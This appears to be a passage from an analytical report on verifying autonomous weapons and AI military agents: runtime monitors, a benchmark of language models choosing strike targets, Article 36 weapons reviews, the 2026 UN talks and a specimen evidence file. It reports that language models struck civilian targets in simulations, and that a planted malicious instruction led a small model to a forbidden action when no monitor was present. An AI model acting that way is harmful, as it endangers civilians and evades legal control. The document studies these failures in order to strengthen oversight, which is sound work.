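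A monitor can detect a failed assumption only if the failure produces some observable sign. For the assumptions a weapon would need, the possibilities might look like this:

| Assumption | Sign that a monitor could detect | Failure that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A withdrawal of authorisation always gets through | A regular test signal stops arriving | Headquarters never sends the withdrawal |
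| The target database is up to date | An entry is older than the limit | A new entry is wrong |
| The classifier recognises every protected object | Two sensors disagree | Both sensors make the same mistake |
| The weapon goes where the agent sends it | Its position departs from the ordered course | The position reading is wrong too |

The classifier is the hardest of these to monitor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm that takes the rule and the rest of the system, and derives the weakest assumption about the neural network's outputs under which the rule holds. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. This can work when dangerous outputs look different from safe ones, but it would do little for distinction, because "tank" is an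 ordinary output whether or not the object is a tank.

Other researchers combine or extend these checks. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, build each monitor from both the rule and a model of the system, so that it can check the rule and the assumptions. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports that adding a monitor kept a system safe in more situations than its design-time assumptions covered. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) aims to let a robot recover by itself after an assumption fails. This is convenient when a robot finds its path blocked, but an armed system that revised its own assumptions and carried on would be operating outside what its reviewers had approved.

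The monitor can be wrong too. Sokolsky and colleagues warn that the software library a program uses to read its inputs may change their format before they reach the monitor. They therefore add a second proof, before deployment, that an alarm corresponds to a broken assumption.

### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the 2025 benchmark that tests language models against targeting law, provides some evidence of what an unmonitored model might do. It covers GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.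 Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, in breach of the principle of distinction. Dual-use strikes aren't necessarily unlawful, but each would need a proportionality assessment. The average number of civilian deaths assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five.

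A simulation allows up to 252 choices of action, with six countries each taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian strike in only about 1.4% of these choices, although such strikes appeared in two thirds of its simulations. A test of single decisions could easily have missed this behaviour.

The rates don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, according to the paper. The casualty figures are rough averages of three historical incidents for each type of target. The models were not compared with human officers, and developers have since replaced all three.

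A monitor could have prevented every civilian strike in this benchmark by blocking five named actions, because their targets were already labeled as civilian in the list. In a real operation, the monitor would have to rely on sensors and intelligence to identify civilian targets.

### A monitor for military staff agents

Kekatos and colleagues tested a blocking monitor on harder rules, in simulations of an agent that arranges the evacuation of wounded soldiers. The agent designates landing zones, requests clearances and shares medical records with allied hospitals, but doesn't control weapons. Many of its possible violations combine steps that are each permitted on their own. For example, an aircraft may fly under the protective medical marking, carry ammunition, or cross the front line, but doing all three at once is improper use of the emblem. It may also be perfidy, a more serious breach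 of the law of war, but that depends on intent, which a monitor can't establish. The monitor therefore blocks the crossing based only on the observable facts.

The method splits each clause of a policy into as many as three parts:

- The spatial part covers where an aircraft may go and which computer networks a record may reach.
- The temporal part covers what must have happened beforehand, and how recently.
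- The textual part covers what the free text of a document says, such as a cargo list that mentions ammunition.

A separate monitor checks each part and returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts are for judgements that rest on a rule of thumb, such as checking for a keyword in a text. The worst verdict decides the outcome. Some conditions only determine whether a clause applies. Crossing the front line, for instance, brings the clause on protective markings into force but is not itself a violation.

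Before the agent's action takes effect, the software tries it on a copy of the simulated world and discards the result if the action fails the rules check. When it refuses an action, the software records the clause and the parts that led to the refusal, and an officer can check this record later.

The researchers wrote nine forbidden sequences of actions. One of the three monitors alone let 78% of them through, and the best pair let through a third. All three together stopped every sequence when the software also blocked presumed violations. When the software referred presumed violations to a human operator instead, one of the nine sequences counted as getting through. A simpler check that considered each action without regard to earlier ones missed two thirds of the forbidden sequences and interfered with a third of the legitimate ones.

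#### Four hundred evacuations

A larger experiment measured how much the monitor reduced performance. In 400 simulated episodes, a planner tried to evacuate an urgent casualty as quickly as possible and deliver the medical record. It knew the travel times and the available actions but not the rules on sharing records. After a refusal, the planner could try another hospital or request the missing approval.

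| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached a violating state | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record was delivered | 100% | 85% |

The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner found a compliant alternative, which usually took two extra actions. It abandoned the other 60 episodes, which account for the whole fall in deliveries. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the planner could not reach any compliant hospital in these episodes, so it could deliver the record only by breaking the rules. The paper also reports 79 episodes without a compliant route and doesn't explain why only 60 failed. Some records contained no protected information, which may account for the difference.

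The fall therefore results from the rule itself, and the monitor was working correctly. Even so, an officer might well decide that getting a wounded soldier to a surgeon matters more than a restriction on medical records. The monitor can't make that decision, so a real system would need to pass such cases quickly to someone with the authority to grant an exception.

#### How far the results go

All the tests ran in simulation, and the researchers designed the scenarios around their own rules, which they acknowledge favors the system. They generated 400 random scenarios for each of two military settings and found no missed violations, but the scenarios were variations on the same few patterns. The textual monitor only looks for words from a fixed list and has no measured error rate, so the results don't show that software can reliably interpret a cargo list.

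The planner in the 400 episodes was also a simple fixed program. Kekatos and colleagues tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but in only 12 episodes per condition. When its input included a planted malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. In ordinary episodes, it reached that state in one episode without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also blocked an average of 4.6 actions per ordinary episode, which busy staff might find a nuisance.

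The study's most general finding is that a correct rule protects only if every relevant action is checked against it and approvals come from someone other than the agent.

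## What a weapons review could take from a proof

Proofs, trials and monitor logs can keep a bad weapon out of service only if someone who can reject the weapon examines them. In many countries, that is the job of the lawyers who conduct weapons reviews.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey, among others, have not joined. Manufacturers have no duty under the article, although they hold most of the evidence.

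Membership in the Protocol is a poor guide to which states conduct reviews. At the 2026 session of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which records the remark, is an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition.

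Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. Sweden has a standing delegation, Britain uses lawyers at the defence ministry's think tank, and each US armed service uses its own lawyers. Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions. They don't have to publish the result and rarely do.

On the usual reading, a reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. For a rifle, this means looking mainly at the bullet, because the soldier who aims the rifle is responsible for distinction. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so the reviewer also has to examine the software and sensors. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say people must be able to foresee such a weapon's effects, limit them as IHL requires, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible.

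### Directive 3000.09

The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has additional rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft from November, still takes the official US definition from the 2023 version.

Under that version, autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review at each stage. Developers must rigorously verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions. It has to work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for further input. After later changes,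 testers must confirm that the critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states.

None of this requires a mathematical proof, but a model checker is well suited to finding new operating states, at least in the decision layer. Comparing its results from before and after an update would show which states the update added.

The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the applicable ROE, which is different from certifying that the machine complies.

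### A lawful weapon and a compliant mission

A weapons review and a check against ROE answer different questions.

| | Weapons review | ROE check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the law prohibit this weapon's normal or expected use? | Will the weapon stay within the directives for this mission? |
| Source of the rules | Treaties and custom that bind the state | A military authority |
| Timing | Before the weapon enters service, and after important changes | Before each mission, and whenever the ROE change |
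| Who decides | The state's reviewers | The commander, with legal advice |

A weapon can pass a weapons review and fail a check of ROE compliance, or the reverse. If the ROE put bridges off-limits, a lawful drone that attacks a bridge the enemy is using to move tanks may have broken only the ROE. Conversely, a treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, even if an agent provably fires them only with a commander's authorisation.

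Reviewers can therefore make more use of a proof that the weapon obeys whichever restrictions the commander activates than of a proof about one mission's ROE, which doesn't answer their question. If the program contains ten rules that a commander can switch on or off, there are 1,024 combinations. A single proof may cover them all, because the environment model can treat each switch as another input. The reviewer could rely on that proof for years while the ROE changed every week. It would not cover an eleventh rule, especially one about something the agent has no belief for, such as fishing boats.

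### The reviewer's questions

#### Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature?

International humanitarian law bans weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. A model checker can rule out some serious faults, such as the agent attacking one truck on an approval given for another. Only trials can show how often the agent's beliefs are false and where the munition lands.

No legal rule sets an error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate, and the judgment also depends on where the weapon operates. A reviewer may find that a weapon distinguishes warships from merchant vessels well enough on the open sea but can't reliably tell military trucks from civilian ones in a city. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows the reviewer to approve the first use and prohibit the second.

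The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon that attacks the bus after it has returned to civilian use hits a civilian object. The restriction would also make a proof more useful, because `hostile_military(o1)` would depend much less on how the object was being used at the time.

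Reviewers must also ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering. That depends mostly on the warhead, and a proof about the decision layer does not help answer the question.

#### Can its users limit its effects?

The GGE worked from a draft that its chair revised several times. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists ways to keep a weapon under control, including limits on its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Such limits are easy to write as formulas:

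```
□(A release(o1) → (B inside_area(o1) ∧ B time_left ∧ B engagements_left))
```

A model checker can prove this, and also that the agent never begins an attack after it believes a stop order has arrived. Engineers have to measure the blast radius, the drift in the navigation system and the delay before a stop order takes effect. A munition flying at 50 metres per second travels 200 metres during a four-second delay.

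The reviewer still has to judge how large an area and how long a mission are acceptable. The longer the weapon searches, the less the commander knows about who is now in the area.

States also disagree about how much foresight the law requires. A later draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Israel's delegation objected that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require foreseeing the weapon's own effects for its use to be lawful. Austria answered that the clause fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously objected to it. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported the exchange in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026).

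#### Is the weapon predictable?

A proof can make the decision layer predictable, but not the beliefs it acts on, so a weapon with an erratic classifier is still unpredictable.

A representative of the University of Nottingham gave the GGE a workable definition, which 한겨레21 reports as the ability to reliably anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. A proof helps with behaviour, but performance requires trials. What counts as foreseeable is a legal judgment. The reviewer can use it to test the proof by listing the conditions the weapon is likely to meet, such as jamming, decoys and refugees on the road, and asking where each appears in the environment model or the trials. If jamming appears in neither, the developer has no evidence about it.

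Turkey told the GGE that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that, but that the weapon must still be predictable. Neither position gives a reviewer a threshold for passing a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted the weapon to be predictable enough to inform human judgment, which suggests a test. The reviewer could describe twenty situations to the officers who will use the weapon, ask them to predict what it will do in each, and compare their predictions with its behaviour in simulation.

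#### What conditions of use should the state impose?

Here a proof can contribute more than to any other question, because its assumptions can become restrictions on the weapon.

| Assumption behind the proof | Possible condition of use |
|---|---|
| Every withdrawal of authorisation reaches the agent | Operate only where the radio link works, and stop attacking if the test signal disappears |
| The database lists every protected site | Operate only in areas that analysts have recently surveyed |
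| The classifier meets the same kinds of vehicle as in its trials | Stay out of towns and other untested surroundings |
| The agent tracks at most three objects at a time | Have the software refuse a fourth |

Trials supply the numbers, such as how many seconds of silence mean that the link has failed. The reviewer then has to judge whether soldiers can meet the conditions under fire, which they almost certainly can't if there are forty. Developers should build as many conditions as possible into the software, as with the limit of three objects, and leave the commander only those that require a person.

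#### Does a later change need a new review?

The December 2025 draft called for a review of any change with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material", saying reviewers are more familiar with that standard, but either word leaves the decision to legal judgment.

A developer can rerun all the proofs after an update, and a property that now fails is a clear warning. But the weapon may behave differently even if every proof still passes. Suppose an update lets the agent believe `hostile_military(o1)` after one hostile label from the classifier instead of three. Every formula about that belief still holds, yet the weapon will probably attack more civilian objects. Only new trials would reveal this, so the reviewer needs to know about changes to the perception software as well as to the agent.

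### Are proofs worth having in a review?

Test reports often leave out the testers' assumptions. Model checking requires an environment model, and reviewers can read the assumptions in it and turn them into conditions of use. They can also require the developer to repeat the checks after every update. If each of the 23 properties of the civil aircraft VEC123 took two hours to check, as the fuel property did, the whole set would take less than two days. The files also provide an audit trail, since someone investigating a bad strike years later could rerun the same program in the same model, which is impossible with a live-fire trial.

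The most serious objection is that officers who hear a weapon is "formally verified" may trust it in situations the proof never covered. Developers can reduce this risk by always quoting the proof with the measured error rates, so that officers see "follows its targeting rule in every modelled run" next to "mistakes up to 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones". This probably won't be enough, because people drop caveats when they pass on good news, and salespeople have an incentive to do so.

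Many reviewers also can't read a temporal formula and would have to rely on the developer to explain it, just as they already rely on engineers for ballistics and doctors for wounds. The state can hire its own specialist to rerun the checks, and the lawyer can test the rule with concrete cases, such as a hospital beside the target. But a small state that buys a weapon from abroad may have no such specialist, and the seller may refuse to supply the program.

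Secrecy is less of a problem for the review than for the public, because government reviewers can hold security clearances and compare the formula with the actual ROE. A state could at least publish the formulas for rules that come from treaties, since the treaties are not secret.

Some weapons may keep learning after the review. Lundgren and Wood write that systems able to learn in real time "almost certainly cannot be subjected to" the testing and verification that weapons require. The simplest answer is to freeze the software during missions and treat any retraining as a change, but a frozen classifier gets worse as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. A state could instead allow learning in the planner and put a fixed monitor between the planner and the weapon, as long as the monitor doesn't rely on beliefs that the learning component supplies.

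Finally, a proof achieves nothing in a state that conducts no reviews, and secret reviews do little to reassure other states. States could offer a little more reassurance by exchanging summaries of their evidence files, which wouldn't reveal their ROE. Britain told the GGE that voluntary exchanges of practice can build international confidence in the standards that states apply. But a United Nations transcript from the session's last evening records Turkey's position that nothing in the final report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state that receives only a summary can't repeat the proof, because it would need the program to do so.

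On balance, a reviewer should want the proofs, as long as they come with trials. Better tools won't do much to fix false assurance or missing reviews, because both depend on how governments behave.

### How aviation treats the same evidence

In civil aviation, formal analysis can already replace some software tests under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The applicant must justify that the method is sound and still test the software on the real hardware. Webster and colleagues likewise proposed their proofs about VEC123 as one kind of evidence, alongside simulated flights.

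Weapons reviewers could copy much of this, in particular the requirement to justify the tool. But an aviation authority is separate from the company that applies for approval, whereas the same government usually buys, uses and reviews a weapon. Weapons reviewers also have no numerical target like aviation's limit on catastrophic faults, and they must allow for an enemy who tries to cause errors. A proof that would satisfy an aviation authority may therefore need far more supporting trials before a weapons reviewer should accept it.

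### Registering weapons and executing their orders

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system that would extend the review to every action the weapon takes. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Digital legal instruments, cryptographically attached to the AI system, would set out what it may do. Software would evaluate each act against these instruments, applying the law in force at that moment.

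The proposal covers all kinds of AI agents, most of them commercial, but its definition explicitly includes autonomous weapons. It also has a section on treating a military mission plan as one of these legal instruments. ROE would fit the same format. For the invented weapons clause, the process might go like this:

1. A military lawyer approves the clause in English and as a formula.
2. The registry records the weapon, the clause and the officer responsible.
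3. The agent requests permission to release a weapon at `o1`.
4. Software aboard the weapon evaluates the clause, checks that whoever authorised the attack had the power to do so, and allows or blocks the release.
5. It records the decision for later investigators.

The main advantage is in steps 2 and 4. Blycha and colleagues argue that controls written only by the organisation deploying an agent can limit what the agent reaches, but can't establish the authority under which it acts. A proof in AJPF likewise can't show that the officer who authorised an attack was entitled to do so.

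AULA would also help with weapons that learn, because it evaluates each act, however the planner chose it. As with any blocking monitor, a reviewer would have to verify only the evaluating software. This works best for clauses with fixed conditions. The proposal also provides for "semantic evaluation", which presumably means interpreting a clause's wording. If a language model interpreted a word like "excessive", the reviewer would again have a component that a model checker can't explore.

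The registry could worsen false assurance because it would add no evidence about the weapon's perception. A registered weapon with a valid instrument and a signed log would look lawful even if it had mistaken a school for a barracks.

Secrecy is also a problem, because Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry and few armed forces would put their ROE in one that outsiders could read. A classified military registry could still record who was responsible, but it would lose much of that independence. The weapon would also need an onboard copy of its instruments in case it lost contact, and that copy couldn't then be updated to reflect a new law or a withdrawn authority.

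If weapons applied the latest law automatically, a badly drafted amendment would also take effect on every connected weapon at once, before anyone had run a model checker on it. New clauses should have to pass the checks before they take effect on a weapon.

Blycha and colleagues list the formal specification, the threat model and empirical validation among their open questions. They also list defence use among the architecture's limits. A reviewer in 2026 could borrow the idea of recording who holds authority, but couldn't rely on AULA as evidence that a weapon is safe.

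### The UN talks of 2026

The GGE met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict specific weapons, such as blinding lasers. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after three years of work. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the report. The changes to the report affect several of the reviewer's questions.

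| Subject | Drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Included | Kept, in paragraph 37 |
| Reviews of modified weapons | Included | Omitted |
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Omitted |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Included | Omitted |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Included | Omitted |

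The December draft stated only that states "should" conduct reviews. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation objected that this was not an obligation. By the last evening, paragraph 37 used "must". Turkey then put on record that it read "must" as referring to each state's existing obligations, so that a state outside the Protocol would take on no new duty. Parties to the Protocol remain bound by Article 36 whatever the report omits, and a heavily modified weapon may well count as a new one.

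Most of the debate about testing concerned realism. Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain thought simulations unnecessary where developers could establish the weapon's performance by other means. Human Rights Watch and 한겨레21 do not list testing among the deletions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later and said that its measures for the different stages of a weapon's life rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Proofs and trials could both help a state meet that requirement, but a reviewer can't tell from the word "understand" how much evidence is enough.

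The report also leaves unclear what a reviewer has to review. Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could include a sensor elsewhere in a military network, just because its data might reach the weapon. Such a sensor might then need an Article 36 review. The chair maintained that the phrase means the same as "functionally integrated", the narrower wording in earlier drafts. Under the broader reading, a developer could no longer limit the proof to one vehicle, and replacing a distant radar might reopen the review.

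The CCW's member states met in November and gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed.

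The conference therefore left the main questions for reviewers open. States have not agreed whether a modified weapon needs another review, how predictable a weapon must be, or what tests it must pass. A developer who wants to sell to several countries should assume that the strictest will ask for repeat reviews, predictability and tests.

### A specimen evidence file

The following file is for the invented weapons clause. The weapon is a drone that attacks military vehicles. The program version, results and limits are also invented.

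#### Claim

In every run within the environment model, the agent releases a weapon at an object only if it believes that the object is a hostile military object, that authorisation to engage it is current, and that a completed search found no protected site within 500 metres.

The claim does not cover proportionality, crews who surrender, or civilians near the target who are not at a protected site.

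#### Proof

The file contains version 3.2 of the agent with its interpreter, the exact formulas given to AJPF, the environment model with three objects, and the log of each completed search or counterexample.

| Check | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent releases a weapon only with all three beliefs, and never with a report of a protected site nearby | Holds | Holds for all three objects |
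| The agent releases a weapon only while the environment model still supplies authorisation | Holds | Holds for all three objects |
| The agent never releases a weapon | Fails | Fails, and the counterexample is a lawful attack |
| A copy of the program that ignores which object the commander authorised obeys the rule | Fails | Fails |

#### Assumptions, test data and conditions of use

| Assumption | Test data | Condition of use |
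|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly believes that an object is hostile and military in at most 2% of encounters | 203 independent trials, no failures | Only the terrain and types of vehicle in the trials |
| It wrongly believes that authorisation is current in at most 0.1% of encounters | 4,093 trials with delays and jamming, no failures | No attack if the test signal has been missing for five seconds |
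| It wrongly believes that the area is clear in at most 5% of encounters with a protected site | 80 trials near such sites, no failures | Only areas where analysts have confirmed the list of sites within seven days |
| The munition lands within 10 metres of its aim point | Live drops in winds of up to 30 km/h | No release in stronger winds |
| The agent tracks no more than three objects | Inspection of the code and a test with a fourth object | The software enforces the limit |

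These trial counts give about 98.3% confidence in each of the three error rates, and therefore 95% confidence in all three together. The error bound for perception then implies that the agent releases a weapon in at most 7.1% of the encounters where the clause forbids it.

The reviewer adds two conditions that don't come from the proof:

- Commanders may use the drone only where they expect the clause to forbid release in at most one encounter in five. If the drone attacks at least 90% of lawful targets, which the developer must also show, this keeps wrongful releases below 2% of the total. The reviewer chose the 2% limit, and another might reasonably choose a lower one.
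- A person must judge proportionality before each attack, then watch the target and stop the attack if the crew surrenders or civilians approach. This condition gives up much of the drone's autonomy, but the evidence doesn't support leaving it out.

#### Triggers for a new review

| Change | Rerun the proofs | Repeat the trials | New legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander activates a rule already in the program and the proof | No | No | No |
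| New ROE mention something the agent has no belief for | Yes | Yes, for the new belief | If the change is material |
| A programmer corrects the agent | Yes, all of them | If inputs or timing change | If the change is material |
| The developer retrains the classifier or changes its threshold | If its outputs change | Yes | Yes |
| The drone moves to a new kind of terrain or conflict | If new inputs are possible | Yes | Yes |
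| The drone receives a larger warhead | If the 500-metre limit changes | Yes | Yes |
| The drone attacks a protected object | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no further attacks until it is complete |

The file should also name the person who must report each kind of change, because an engineer who retrains a classifier may not think of the result as a new weapon.
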